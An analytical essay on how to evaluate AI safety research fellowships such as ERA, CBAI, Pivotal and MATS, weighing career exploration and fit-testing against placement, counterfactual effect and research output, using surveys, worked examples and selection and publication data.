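# Judging AI safety fellowships by career exploration or by research output

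## The fellowships and what they count as success

A research fellowship in AI safety is a full-time programme, usually nine to twelve weeks long, in which someone new to the field carries out a research project with guidance from an experienced researcher. Fellows do not receive a degree or a guaranteed job. AI safety covers technical work on keeping advanced AI systems under human control and governance work on the laws, standards and company policies that should apply to them. The organisation running the fellowship pays a stipend, provides a desk and weekday meals, and recruits the mentors, most of whom work at AI companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, at universities, or at the UK's AI Security Institute.

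Four such programmes are ERA in Cambridge, England; the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) in Cambridge, Massachusetts; Pivotal in London; and MATS, originally short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, in Berkeley and London. People still call them summer fellowships, but ERA's next cohort runs from January to March 2027, and MATS moved to three cohorts a year in 2026.

Three of the four fellowships grew out of groups concerned with existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. In 2022, SERI at Stanford, CHERI in Switzerland and CERI at Cambridge ran summer research programmes on these risks. MATS began as a SERI programme called SERI MATS. More than 60% of the Cambridge fellows in 2022 were undergraduates. In 2023 the Cambridge fellowship moved to a new nonprofit project, ERA, which said it chose a new name partly because people confused the acronyms.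 CHERI became Pivotal Research in 2024 and renamed its fellowship to match.

### From application to next job

Suppose a physics graduate who has never worked on AI safety applies to MATS. The first form takes a few hours. MATS asks for two longer written answers, a 20-minute reasoning test and the names of two references. Applicants to the track for experimental work on AI models then take one or two standard tests of research taste and technical skill. The coding test alone takes three to five hours. Those who get through rank the "streams" they would like to join, each of which consists of one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. The mentors read the applications, often add their own interviews and work tests, and rank the applicants. MATS combines the two sets of rankings to decide who gets an offer.

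At ERA, the same graduate would go through these steps in a different order. According to ERA's *About the Fellowship*, applicants spend about two hours on short essay questions, and roughly the top 20% go on to a first interview. A shorter second interview follows, with reference checks. ERA works out project ideas with the new fellows and looks for mentors only after making its offers. A research manager on ERA's staff makes the match, and ERA warns applicants in its *Frequently Asked Questions* not to expect any particular mentor. ERA's interviewers therefore have to judge applicants before their projects exist, whereas a mentor who picks an applicant can look for someone able to advance a known research agenda.

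Fellows spend the first weeks settling on a question. In a guide for applicants, MATS (2026) described fellows refining or rethinking an initial idea with their mentor, and learning what good progress looks like when nobody has set the task in advance. The first milestone has usually been a written research plan. After that, fellows work mostly alone or alongside other fellows. An ERA mentor gives one hour-long call a week, about ten hours over the whole fellowship, and CBAI mentors give one to two hours a week. Research managers provide some further support by following up on stalled projects and commenting on plans. At MATS and Pivotal, they also advise on careers.

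The main programme ends with a presentation. MATS fellows show a poster at a symposium that people from the field attend. ERA fellows give a talk and hand in a written output, which may be a policy brief, a technical report, documented code or a strategy for founding a new organisation. Pivotal fellows usually produce a paper or a policy brief.

About three quarters of MATS fellows continue after the first twelve weeks into an extension of six to twelve months, with a stipend, mentoring and money for computing. MATS decides who continues based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's milestones. MATS estimates that the extension accounts for about 60% of all the time fellows spend in the programme, so judging it by the work completed in twelve weeks leaves out more than half of that time.

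Pivotal offers extensions of up to six months and accepted about 90% of those who applied from a recent cohort. ERA reserves extended posts of six months or more for its "top fellows". CBAI extended about half of its first cohort for one to four months and has since raised the maximum to six. After the extension, or directly after the symposium, fellows may take a job at a safety organisation, start a PhD, found a new organisation, join another fellowship, or return to a previous field such as physics.

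### Four programmes side by side

The table below uses the latest figures that each programme or a listing of it gave in 2026. CBAI's figures are for its summer round and come from Ogar (2026), *CBAI Summer Research Fellowship in AI Safety 2026 (Fully-funded)*, except for the cohort size, which comes from AI Safety Tracker's *CBAI Summer Research Fellowship 2026*. That size is consistent with a plan to double the cohort in CBAI's job advertisement, *Research Program Associate, AI Safety*. Pivotal's cohort size and stipend come from Häberli, Tilman and colleagues (2026), *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)*. Its length is about to change to 15 weeks, starting with the January cohort, according to a later announcement by Tobias H. The MATS length and stipend are for winter 2027, but the cohort size is for summer 2026, which Longterm Wiki lists as the largest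 cohort MATS had run.

| Programme | Length | Cohort | Stipend | Who chooses the project | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERA | 10 weeks | 30–35 | £10,000 | Fellow and ERA staff, after admission | Accelerate talent, advance research and build organisations |
| CBAI | 9 weeks | 30 | $10,000 | Mentors list projects they want to pursue; applicants apply to them | Support researchers who want to advance their careers in AI safety |
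| Pivotal | 9 weeks (15 from January 2027) | About 25 | £6,000, or £8,000 for senior fellows | Applicants pick a mentor, who sets the direction | Find strong new researchers and put them to work on AI risk |
| MATS | 12 weeks | 120 | $19,200 | Fellow and mentor together, within the mentor's stream | Train the next generation of AI safety researchers and founders |

The stipends are hard to compare directly because the fellowships handle housing differently. MATS houses its fellows, CBAI houses those who come from outside Cambridge, and Pivotal adds £2,000 towards rent for people who do not live in London. ERA fellows find and pay for their own rooms. MATS is also by far the largest of the four, so a fair comparison of papers or jobs requires dividing by the number of fellows.

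The column on projects reflects a difference in design. Pivotal moved towards the MATS arrangement in 2025, when it began asking applicants to choose mentors first. Its stated aim has also changed. In April 2026 Häberli and colleagues presented the fellowship as a way to increase the number of talented people working on AI, while the later announcement emphasizes finding "the strongest new researchers" and setting them to work. One sentence in an advertisement is weak evidence of a change in policy, but a selection committee would choose somewhat different people under each version.

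### Four things to count

Research output is the easiest measure to see. It consists of the papers, posts, policy reports, code and other work that fellows produce. Fellows have a first version by the final week because the programme asks for one, and a conference paper may follow some months later. Unlike the other measures, research output is something the programme lists and outsiders can read and judge for themselves.

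It takes longer to see how much others use the work. In January 2026, MATS reported more than 160 papers with 7,800 citations. The announcement for its winter 2027 cohort, which closed to applicants in September, reported more than 215 publications and 17,000 citations, an increase of about a third in papers and more than double the citations. Some of those citations surely went to new papers, but a count taken on the last day of a fellowship would have included almost none of them.

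Career clarity is how well a fellow knows, after the programme, which work to pursue. Much of it comes from fit tests, in which someone tries a kind of work to find out whether they are suited to it and want to do it. A negative result can still be a success. If the physics graduate spends ten weeks on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models), dislikes it and decides to try policy work instead, the graduate has learned something useful and perhaps saved several years. Only the fellow can report this, typically in a survey at the end of the programme. That is early to ask, and also awkward, because the fellow has just spent weeks as the guest of the people who wrote the survey and may want an extension or a reference from them.

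Programmes more often advertise satisfaction ratings. MATS reports an average of 9.4 out of 10, and Pivotal reports 8.8 for quality. Häberli and colleagues sensibly warn that such scores are easy to game and "not the same as research impact". The scores don't measure career clarity either, since a fellow can enjoy the programme and still leave undecided.

Placement is a fellow's later job, study place or grant in AI safety, and the placement rate is the share of alumni, or of those who answer a survey, who have one. Placement takes a year or more to observe, largely because many fellows first spend six or twelve months on an extension. MATS now limits its published rate to people who graduated before 2026. Alumni supply the facts, in surveys or on public profiles, and the programme uses its judgement to decide what counts. Pivotal's list of alumni destinations includes government institutes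 and AI companies, but also doctoral programmes and Anthropic's fellowship. A move from one fellowship to another may be a good step, but it is not yet a settled career.

All three of these measures describe what happened after a fellowship, but not how much of it the fellowship caused. Measuring that requires the counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the programme. If Y₁ is the outcome for a person who does the fellowship, and Y₀ is the outcome the same person would have had otherwise, the effect is Y₁ − Y₀. Y can stand for papers written, clarity about a career or having a job in the field, so the counterfactual effect applies to each of the other measures. Nobody observes it directly, because each person either does the fellowship or does not.

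Placement counts can greatly overstate a programme's effect on employment. Suppose MATS and Pivotal both offer someone a place, and either would lead to the same job. Whichever programme they join will record a placement, but its counterfactual effect on their employment is zero. Selective admissions make such cases more likely. Pivotal accepts around 3% of applicants, so a cohort of 25 implies roughly 800 applicants, and people selected from a pool that size tend to have other good options.

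A fellowship's effect on someone's career can only be estimated, and sometimes the estimate comes from alumni. MATS quotes Marius Hobbhahn, a former fellow who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research: "Apollo almost certainly would not have happened without MATS." Hobbhahn is well placed to judge, but this is still one person's guess about what would have happened otherwise, and MATS chose to publish it. A programme or funder could instead compare the later careers of applicants who scored just below the admission line with those of fellows who scored just above it. This would be better evidence, provided that the two groups really are alike. It would also take as long as measuring placement does, and many of the rejected applicants will have joined another fellowship in the meantime, so for them the comparison would be between two programmes rather than between a programme and none.

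### Several aims at once

All four programmes use more than one of these measures. ERA describes its mission as accelerating talent, advancing research and building organisations. CBAI advertises its first cohort by both the jobs that fellows took at the AI safety organisations Goodfire and Redwood and the papers they placed at NeurIPS and ICLR, two leading machine-learning conferences. A listing of its spring round, *Research Fellow (Spring 2026)*, tags it both as a way to test one's fit for a career and as a way to have direct impact. MATS trains people, but it decides on their extensions partly by reviewing their research.

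For most fellows, these aims usually support each other. A good paper helps its author get a job, and writing it is a fair test of whether the author likes research. The disagreement is therefore about which aim should take priority when they conflict, which happens mainly because places and mentors are scarce. Reuben (2026), in *Apply to the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship 2027*, describes "only a handful of mentors and organisations" working on the problem.

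Suppose a fellowship has one place left and two candidates. One is a postdoctoral researcher who already knows which career to pursue and will very probably finish a publishable paper. The other is a second-year undergraduate who may produce no research that anyone reads, but who could learn in ten weeks whether to pursue this work as a career. A programme that puts output first would take the postdoc, while one that puts career clarity first has good reason to take the undergraduate. A programme that judges itself by job placement would also prefer the postdoc, at least over the first year or two, because the undergraduate still has a degree to finish. A programme that judges itself by its counterfactual effect could prefer either candidate, depending on what the postdoc would have done that summer without the fellowship.

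The same conflict can come up halfway through a project. In week six, our physics graduate has a dull but workable result and increasingly suspects that policy would suit them better. The research manager can help turn the result into a paper or spend those hours arranging conversations with people who work in government, but seldom has time to do both properly before the symposium.

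## The case for judging by career exploration

If a programme put career exploration first, its research manager would spend those hours on the conversations. The graduate is about to choose what to work on for years, and a better choice is probably worth more than one dull paper.

ERA set out the fullest version of this argument in 2023, when its fellowship lasted eight weeks and covered existential risks of every kind, including nuclear war and climate change. It published a theory of change, a step-by-step explanation of how the staff expected the programme to achieve its goals. Fellows were to understand existential risk better, gain research skills, test their fit for a career in the field, and get to know other researchers. ERA expected them to have better skills and more career clarity by the end of the summer, and to go on to relevant careers and better research in the long term.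 The fellow's project largely served these goals, since working on a real question for two months gives someone a fair idea of what the job is like. ERA also listed sparse research output among the ways the fellowship could fail.

The staff also stated their confidence in each assumption behind the plan. They had high confidence that fellows wanted to learn, but only medium confidence that hands-on research helps people assess a career. The previous year's fellows had rated testing fit highly. However, ERA acknowledged a 2004 study by Callanan and Benzing that linked completing an internship to finding career-oriented work, but not to greater confidence that the job was a good fit.

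ERA had low confidence in only one assumption, that fellows would stay in existential risk research. Some fellows came to find out whether the work suited them, and some of those would presumably find that it didn't. A programme that judged itself by placement would have to treat this as a serious weakness, but for ERA it followed from one of its objectives.

ERA's staff raised a problem with this approach. If fellows who stay and fellows who move to other worthwhile work both count as successes, it is unclear what would count as a failure. The staff asked whether there was any reliable way to tell real success from rationalising whatever happened. ARENA, a five-week course in London that teaches machine-learning skills for AI safety, has the same problem. In May and June 2026, it asked its 26 participants before and after the course how confident they were that AI safety was the right field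 for them. The average rose from 7.4 to 8.7 out of 10. ARENA took the rise as a sign that the course works as a fit test, and added that it would regard a fall as "an equally useful outcome", so only an unchanged score would count against the course.

One solution is to ask why each fellow stayed or left. ERA had already named a bad reason for leaving: the programme itself gave someone a poor impression of the field. Staying can also be a failure, if a fellow who dislikes research takes the next research post because everyone else in the office is applying for one. A fellow who is as undecided in the last week as in the first has not had much of a test of their fit, whatever they do next.

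ERA has since moved somewhat towards output. It now asks that the required written work be rigorous, clear and useful to decision-makers. On its home page, ERA still invites fellows to work on "questions you believe are important", but also tells them to build a research portfolio. In 2023, ERA published the story of a fellow who was unsure about staying in the field for long. *Alumni outcomes* now features 27 of ERA's more than 200 former fellows, and all 27 work to reduce risks from AI. That selection is understandable in an advertisement, but it leaves out fellows who learned in Cambridge that they would rather do something else.

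### What a fit test is worth

An example with invented numbers shows why it might be a good result when some fellows leave the field. Suppose a career in AI safety research is worth 10 if the person is suited to it and 0 if not. Their best career outside the field is worth 5 either way, and they have a 0.6 chance of being suited to research. Without a test of whether they are suited, research is the better choice, because it is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. Now suppose a fellowship shows for certain whether the person is suited. Suited people stay and unsuited people leave, so the average rises to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8.

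Of 100 such fellows, the 60 who are suited to research would have gone into it anyway, so the test changes nothing for them. The whole gain comes from the 40 who leave, each of whom moves from a career worth 0 to one worth 5. Their leaving also lowers the placement rate from 100% to 60%. Career clarity and placement therefore conflict as measures here, and anyone judging by placement alone would conclude that the fellowship had done harm.

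The two measures conflict less than this suggests, because a fellow who gives up interpretability for AI policy still counts as a placement. They differ only for people who leave the field altogether. The result also depends on valuing the outside career at 5. A funder who cares only about work on AI safety would value it at 0, and the average with the test would then be 6, no better than without it. (Such a funder might still want the test if unsuited researchers do damage, for instance by using up a mentor's time.) How much a programme should care about fit tests therefore depends heavily on whether it counts the good its former fellows do elsewhere.

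Real fit tests also make mistakes. Suppose the fellowship gives the right answer with probability q, whether or not the person is suited, and fellows always act on the answer. The average value is then:

0.6 × (10q + 5(1 − q)) + 0.4 × 5q = 3 + 5q

A test that is right 80% of the time yields 7, which is half the gain of a perfect one. One that is right 60% of the time yields 6, which is no better than skipping it. A fellowship of a couple of months can be a misleading test, because a badly chosen question or an absent mentor can make it miserable. A second fellowship may help. Almost a third of ERA fellows did another fellowship before or after, according to *Where do AI Safety fellows go?*, although some were surely looking for a job rather than testing their fit again.

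Another limitation is that a research fellowship mostly tests whether someone is suited to research. *AI Safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers* argues that almost all entry programmes target researchers, despite broad agreement that research is not the field's most neglected career. Someone who does badly at research has learned little about whether they could run an organisation. The *Sydney AI Safety Fellowship Review*, by contrast, describes a small fellowship in which only one participant had a research project. The others spent their time working out whether to move their careers or planned PhDs towards AI safety. This was career exploration, although they were planning careers rather than trying them.

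### What fellows reported in 2022

The best evidence on whether fellowships change people's minds comes from the summer of 2022, when SERI, CHERI and CERI jointly surveyed their fellows at the start, middle and end. The evidence is thin, because 50 of the 78 fellows answered the final survey and the organisers could match only 25 of those to answers from the start. Many fellows had skipped a round, and the organisers discarded four sets of answers because fellows had made up identical anonymous codes.

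At the start, fellows put their chance of spending at least five years in a job closely related to existential risk at about 0.8 on average, and this did not measurably rise. Their average comfort with taking on a long research project also stayed flat, as many fellows gained a little and a few lost a lot. They mainly chose networking, learning to do research, and becoming stronger candidates for academic jobs as the most valuable parts of the fellowship.

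The average is the wrong way to judge fit-testing. People arrived fairly sure of their careers and left about as sure, but a good fit test should leave the average unchanged if fellows' first estimates are accurate. In the invented example, everyone starts at 0.6. After a perfect test, 60 people are at 1 and 40 are at 0, so the average is still 0.6. Similarly, if ten fellows start at 0.8, the figure from 2022, and eight finish at 0.95 and two at 0.2, the average is still 0.8, but two people may have avoided years in the wrong job.

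The same reasoning weakens ARENA's 1.3-point rise as evidence that the program tests fit. Participants may have underrated their fit beforehand or just had a good month. Better evidence is that 18 of the 26 participants said their career goals had shifted at least partly, though only four called the change significant.

The important measure is therefore how much each fellow's estimate changed. In 2022, the estimates of SERI and CERI fellows mostly changed little. CHERI fellows started out less committed and changed more. Four of them lowered their estimates significantly, and another had the largest increase of any fellow. CHERI had deliberately admitted some people who were new to the subject, partly because it expected to make more difference to them. With so few matched answers, a handful of people account for the whole pattern, but it is what one would expect if fit tests mainly help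 people who are unsure.

The few sharp falls in comfort with research are harder to interpret. Some of those fellows may have usefully discovered that research was not for them, while others may have been suited to it but had a discouraging summer. The organisers asked about specific career options only at the start, so the survey could not detect some gains in career clarity. For example, a fellow could switch from research to policy while remaining 80% sure of an existential-risk career.

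### Whom to admit

Keeping the invented values but changing the person's starting chance of being suited shows who benefits most from a perfect test.

| Chance of being suited | Average without a test | Average with a perfect test | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 9.75 | 0.25 |

People who are torn between the two careers gain the most from the test. Below 0.5, the person would have stayed out of research without it, so the gain comes from those who discover that they should join, and they would count towards the programme's placement rate. At 0.95, the person has little left to learn. An admissions committee that took this seriously would look for able people who are undecided, but the usual questions about motivation and knowledge of the field tend to favour people who have already made up their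 minds.

ERA's selection in 2023 reflected an interest in both research output and career exploration. ERA planned for about 20 fellows, received 631 applications from 556 people, interviewed 80 and took 31. Interviewers asked applicants about their chosen subject and tested how clearly they reasoned about unfamiliar questions. But ERA's *Hiring Retrospective* also describes several applicants as over-qualified, and says the staff should have explained better whom the programme would help most. A programme would have little reason to complain about over-qualified applicants if its places were meant to produce papers rather than to benefit the fellows.

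The staff also wondered whether to favour people without other great options, which might have increased ERA's counterfactual effect. They chose not to ask applicants what they would do if rejected, because that would give them a reason to make their alternatives look worse. That seems right, but a programme can ask after it has made its offers. The organisers of the 2022 survey did this, and common answers included an internship outside the field, studying or doing research alone, and nothing related to a career. Such answers come too late for that year's selection, but over a few years they could show which kinds of applicant tend to have few alternatives.

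Some of ERA's 2023 fellows had applied in several subjects and got a place in one that did not match their career plans. Someone who wants to work on AI learns little about their fit for it from a summer on nuclear risk, even if they write a good paper.

### Projects that fellows choose

In 2022, most CERI fellows said that more than half of the idea for their project was their own, while almost every SERI fellow said that less than half was. ERA kept CERI's approach the following year by having fellows propose their own topics before they had a mentor. It wanted people who could construct new research agendas, and thought training alone would not produce them.

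This arrangement suits a fit test because finding a good question is a large part of a researcher's job. A fellow who gets the question from a mentor, as happens where mentors select fellows for their own agendas, may never try that part. But a beginner's question can turn out to be hopeless, and the fellow may wrongly conclude that they are bad at research, which lowers q in the example.

Research managers can prevent some of this. In a post on managing early-career researchers, ERA described spending one to three hours meeting with each fellow, before or early in the fellowship, to discuss why the project would matter, followed by an hour-long meeting every week. Managers also spent up to an hour a week exploring ideas with each fellow, including career options and the fellow's biggest uncertainties, but some fellows got none of this time. ERA defined the goal of research management as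 better research output. So even at the programme that had made fit tests a formal objective, the staff member who worked most closely with a fellow was there mainly for the project. If the programme were judged by career clarity, the career conversation would probably have the fixed weekly slot.

Fellows also favoured research, although ERA had told them that "the process is more important than the destination" and had planned to shift its events towards networking as the summer went on. The shift mostly did not happen, partly because August is a bad month for events and partly because fellows wanted more time for their research.

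### Checking what fellows report

Measuring career clarity still means relying on the fellow's own word. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, faced the same problem when it tracked "significant plan changes" every month. Its *New definition of a significant plan change* counts one when someone says that 80,000 Hours caused them to change their intended career path in a way they think increases their lifetime impact. 80,000 Hours left a separate evaluation, every year or two, to judge whether the changes were improvements and whether they would have happened anyway.

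Specific questions make it harder for fellows to give flattering answers. In its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS asked fellows at the start and the end what obstacles they faced to a career in the field. By the end, fellows reported fewer obstacles overall, but funding had become a bigger one, and over 60% still named their publication record. In early 2026, ARENA asked participants how accurately, in hindsight, they had rated their own knowledge before the course. Roughly equal numbers said they had overestimated it, underestimated it and rated it accurately. The question is useful because people who discover how little they knew may rate themselves lower after the course, even if they learned a great deal.

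A fellowship could go further by recording fellows' plans before it begins. Each fellow would write down the careers they were considering, a probability for each, and what would change their mind. Someone outside the programme would keep the answers and ask the same questions in the last week and again a year or two later. A random code for each fellow would keep the answers anonymous without the clashes of 2022.

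The outsider could then score the probabilities. A common method is to square the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. Suppose a fellow gives a 0.6 chance before the programme, and 0.9 after it, of working in AI safety two years later. If the fellow is working in the field by then, the error falls from 0.16 to 0.01. If not, it rises from 0.36 to 0.81, so enthusiasm that wears off counts against the programme. A fellow who drops to 0.1 and leaves the field scores just as well at the end as one who rises to 0.9 and stays. ERA's staff could also define failure as a cohort whose forecasts were no better at the end of the summer than at the beginning.

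Forecasts improve even without a fellowship as job offers and rejections arrive, so applicants who narrowly missed selection would have to answer the same questions for comparison. The score also measures where a fellow ends up more than whether that career suits them. Someone well suited to research may fail to find a post, which is a good reason to also ask mentors, in confidence, whether each fellow is good at research.

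## The case for judging by research output

Anyone can read a finished paper, whereas only the programme's staff hear what a mentor says in confidence about a fellow. A funder who doubts a programme's account of its summer can send five of its papers to independent researchers and ask whether they learned anything from them.

A fellow's research may also be useful even if they never do any more. PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) runs a summer fellowship for researchers from fields such as biology. Its review of the 2024 round describes a project by Matthew Clarke, who came from biomedical research. Clarke studied sparse autoencoders, tools that split an AI model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret, and found that the features do not occur independently of one another. Other people who use these tools can build on that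 result.

A paper also helps a fellow get a job. Most MATS fellows in the winter of 2023–24 still saw their publication record as an obstacle at the end of the programme. CBAI tells applicants that they will "build professional credentials" by contributing to papers, posts or demonstrations.

Finally, requiring fellows to finish a piece of research makes the fellowship a more realistic test of fit. Researchers spend much of their time fixing code, rerunning failed experiments and dropping claims that the data doesn't support. A fellow who spends ten weeks reading and talking to people may decide that they love research without having done much of it. In the earlier example, a more realistic test would raise q, the chance that the fellowship gives the right answer. So even a programme that cared only about career clarity would have reason to ask for a finished piece of work, though it would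 have less reason to count papers, since a fellow who tries hard and fails also learns something.

### Choosing the mentor first

Pivotal began asking applicants to choose mentors first in 2025. It said projects would be "well-scoped from the start", because the mentors had already thought about which contributions would be most valuable. It described the fellowship as centred on "high-quality research output", most commonly a paper. Applicants could still ask Pivotal to match them with a mentor, but it "highly" recommended that anyone open to this also apply to ERA. People who don't yet know what they want to work on probably have the most to gain from exploring, and Pivotal was in effect pointing them to another programme.

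Mentors now shape much of the application process. In 2026, Pivotal asked applicants to complete a separate section for each mentor, and gave shortlisted applicants a work task specific to the mentor. It told applicants that a strong match with a mentor can often matter more than their overall background. CBAI's mentors can set a question, test task or coding exercise, and they interview applicants themselves.

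If the aim is a good paper in nine weeks, it makes sense for the fellow to start on a question that an experienced researcher thinks is worth answering and possible to answer. A mentor who gives an hour or two a week can then spend that time on the results, instead of using the first month to help the fellow find a topic.

CBAI particularly emphasizes conference papers. In a job advertisement, *Research Manager AI Safety*, it led with a spotlight paper from its first summer cohort at a NeurIPS workshop on interpretability, followed by papers at ICLR. Its call for spring fellows shortened this to say that fellows had "been accepted into NeurIPS and ICLR". The shorter version sounds more impressive because a workshop is usually easier to get into than the main conference. Outsiders can check claims about output, but only by looking up the paper.

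MATS also uses mentor-led selection, which it calls a "chain of trust". For the winter of 2024–25, MATS recruited 12 advisors to rate prospective mentors. It generally accepted those with an average rating of at least 7 out of 10, and took some with lower ratings to keep a range of research topics. The mentors then chose the fellows, who often chose their own projects. This process lets MATS support work that its own staff may not be expert enough to judge.

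Ryan Kidd of MATS argued against a suggestion that MATS admit some fellows by lottery to measure the program's effect. He argued that mentors, not fellows, are MATS's main client. Mentors volunteer their time, and the best of them want to work only with the strongest applicants. MATS can't make them take anyone else, and would upset them if it tried. Kidd also thinks that strong mentors are much rarer than strong fellows.

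That is a good reason to let mentors choose, although willing mentors were not scarce in 2024–25, when 87 applied and together asked for 223 fellows, while MATS expected to admit 80 fellows. Kidd's argument therefore depends on how much better the best mentors are than the rest. It also doesn't show that mentors choose the people who would gain most, or even those who would do the best research, since a mentor may reasonably prefer someone who can run the mentor's next experiment.

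### Who gets a place

The most detailed evidence on selection at MATS comes from *MATS fellow selection*, an unsigned analysis on a public website, dated 10 May 2026. Its author writes as if from inside MATS, to help design the autumn 2026 round, and uses applications, mentors' ratings and alumni records that an outsider would not normally have. But the site does not identify the author or indicate whether MATS endorses the conclusions.

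According to the analysis, about 2,200 people applied for summer 2026. In the track for experimental work on AI models, MATS scored each remaining applicant's research skills and multiplied that score by 1 if their experience was directly relevant, 0.85 if it was adjacent and 0.6 if it was distant. It then calculated a combined score, weighting the adjusted research score at 50%, technical skills at 35% and soft skills at 15%. The roughly 600 people with the highest combined scores could then apply to individual mentors, and MATS made about 120 offers.

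Suppose our physics graduate and an engineer who has trained language models both get 8 out of 10 for everything. The engineer's experience is directly relevant, so the engineer keeps a combined score of 8. The graduate's experience is distant, so the graduate gets:

0.5 × 0.6 × 8 + 0.35 × 8 + 0.15 × 8 = 6.4

That adjustment makes sense if the programme wants results in twelve weeks, because the engineer already knows the tools. It also disadvantages people changing fields, who may have more to learn from a fit test. ERA, by contrast, worried in 2023 about admitting over-qualified people.

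PIBBSS offers some evidence that experience leads to better output. Its fellows typically have a PhD or more, and one in 2024 was an assistant professor. PIBBSS reported that the 2024 fellows were more senior on average than the 2023 fellows, and that this led to "more sophisticated and complete research outputs". Six of eight mentors rated the outcomes 7 out of 10 or higher.

Experience probably makes some difference, but this comparison can't show how much. In the same year, PIBBSS moved the fellowship to a shared AI safety office in London, extended it to a three-month residency and hired a dedicated programme director. Any of these changes could have improved the work. There were also only about a dozen fellows, and PIBBSS was judging its own programme.

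A programme that selects for output can still bring new people into the field, because senior researchers can be new to AI safety, as Clarke was. It has much less room for beginners at research, such as the second-year undergraduate competing with a postdoc for the last place.

Mentor-led projects also make it harder to change direction. A mentor who studies interpretability may have little advice for a physics graduate who becomes interested in policy in week six. The mentor may also be counting on the result, perhaps as a co-author, and so have a reason to recommend finishing the paper first. A programme that counts papers also tends to favour questions likely to produce them. Someone who spends three months examining whether a popular research agenda makes sense could do more valuable work than a paper and have little to hand in.

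### What publication counts measure

The same analysis tracks publications by MATS alumni. The figures below are from Part C3, *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, and count fellows with at least one tracked publication by May 2026. Fellows who took part more than once appear only under their latest cohort. MATS called the extension that followed cohort 5.0 "5.1", and later labels in the table are assumed to work the same way.

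| Cohort | Main programme only | Continued into an extension |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) |
| 6 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) |
| 7 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) |
| 8 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) |
| 9 | 12 of 87 (14%) | No separate figure yet |

Early publication counts mostly measure how much time has passed. The publication rate fell from 62% in cohort 6.0 to 14% in cohort 9.0, but the author estimates that the earlier fellows had about two years to publish and the later ones about six months. Part C4, *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, reports an average mentor rating of 7.5 out of 10 for cohort 9.0, the highest of the four cohorts with ratings.

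A fair comparison would measure every cohort's output over the same period, such as two years from its first day. Programmes tend to advertise running totals instead. MATS reports an h-index of 59, meaning that 59 of its papers have at least 59 citations each. Like the total number of papers, an h-index hardly ever falls, so it wouldn't reveal a bad year.

The author also tested whether applications predict who will publish. The usual measure, the AUC (area under the curve), is the probability that the prediction ranks a randomly chosen fellow who published above a randomly chosen fellow who didn't, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. In the four cohorts tested, the AUC was between 0.72 and 0.78.

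These results are in-sample, meaning the author tested each formula on the same people used to create it. A formula can fit the quirks of a small group and then predict less well for new people. One cohort had only 21 fellows, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.56 to 0.97, so the formula's predictions could be nearly useless or excellent.

In the two most recent cohorts, the best single predictor of later publication was the reviewers' score for an applicant's existing publication record. A programme judged by its papers can therefore raise its count by admitting people who already publish, even if it does nothing for them. Doing so might reduce its counterfactual effect.

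Predicting how well fellows do during the programme is harder still. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (Part C2) found that the available application data accounted for 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort. It concludes that selectors can hope to identify people who are unlikely to succeed, but that ranking the top fifth precisely is largely guesswork.

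Part C1, *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, covers three cohorts that took the same coding test. Scores predicted who got in, with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.78, but their correlation with mentor ratings was between −0.18 and 0.02, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. The correlations are based on the 57 to 71 fellows per cohort who had both a score and ratings. Part C1 recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

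That may be right, but the data cover only people who got in, which can hide a real relationship. Suppose each applicant is either strong or weak at coding and at research judgement, with equal numbers of all four combinations. Each strength adds 2 points to a mentor's rating, which starts at 4. Among all applicants, strong coders would average 7 and weak coders 5. Now suppose people with both strengths take jobs instead, and MATS admits only those with exactly one. Every fellow gets a 6, so coding appears to make no difference, although it matters as much as research judgement.

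Something like this may have happened at MATS. In two of the three cohorts, fellows with higher coding scores got noticeably lower ratings for their commitment to the mission, and in one of those two, also for their knowledge of AI safety. It is more likely that mentors accepted some weaker coders because they were impressive in other ways than that coding skill makes people care less about safety. Part A8, *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*, notes that correlations for a different test would probably be higher across the whole applicant pool. The coding test could therefore still be useful for screening out weak applicants, even if it does little to predict which admitted fellows will do best.

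### Does an early paper predict a research career?

If papers written in training predicted who would have a good research career, a programme could use them as an early sign of its long-term results. Fellowships are too new to provide much evidence on this, but medicine has some.

In *Admissions to MD-PhD programs*, Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which of 255 graduates, who had trained as both doctors and researchers at two American medical schools and finished all their training, would work somewhere suited to research. This included universities, government agencies and drug companies, but not private practice, consulting, law or finance. They developed the prediction on 70% of the graduates and tested it on the other 30%, repeating this 20 times, which is a tougher test than the in-sample one for MATS. Adding the number of papers from the PhD and the standing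 of the journals did not improve the prediction.

Brass and colleagues acknowledge that their sample of 255 people may be too small. The result also covers only graduates, all of whom were good enough to get in and finish, so it has the same weakness as the coding-test data. Working at a university is a loose measure of success, since someone can work at one without producing much research.

*Predicting academic career outcomes by predoctoral publication record* (Tregellas, Smucny and colleagues, 2018) provides contrary evidence. It covers 363 biomedical PhD graduates from the University of Colorado, 40 of whom had become professors at universities that grant PhDs. The professors had published an average of 2.25 first-author papers during their PhDs, compared with 1.63 for the other graduates. Each additional first-author paper was associated with about 64% higher odds of becoming a professor,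 but papers on which the student was not first author made no clear difference. However, only about a quarter of the graduates the study's model identified as likely professors had become one.

The training in *Scientific activity by medical students* is closer in length to a fellowship. All the students had to do a full-time research project of at least 14 weeks, and those who published before graduating were almost twice as likely to publish afterwards. The difference could come from ability, interest, a helpful supervisor or confidence from early success.

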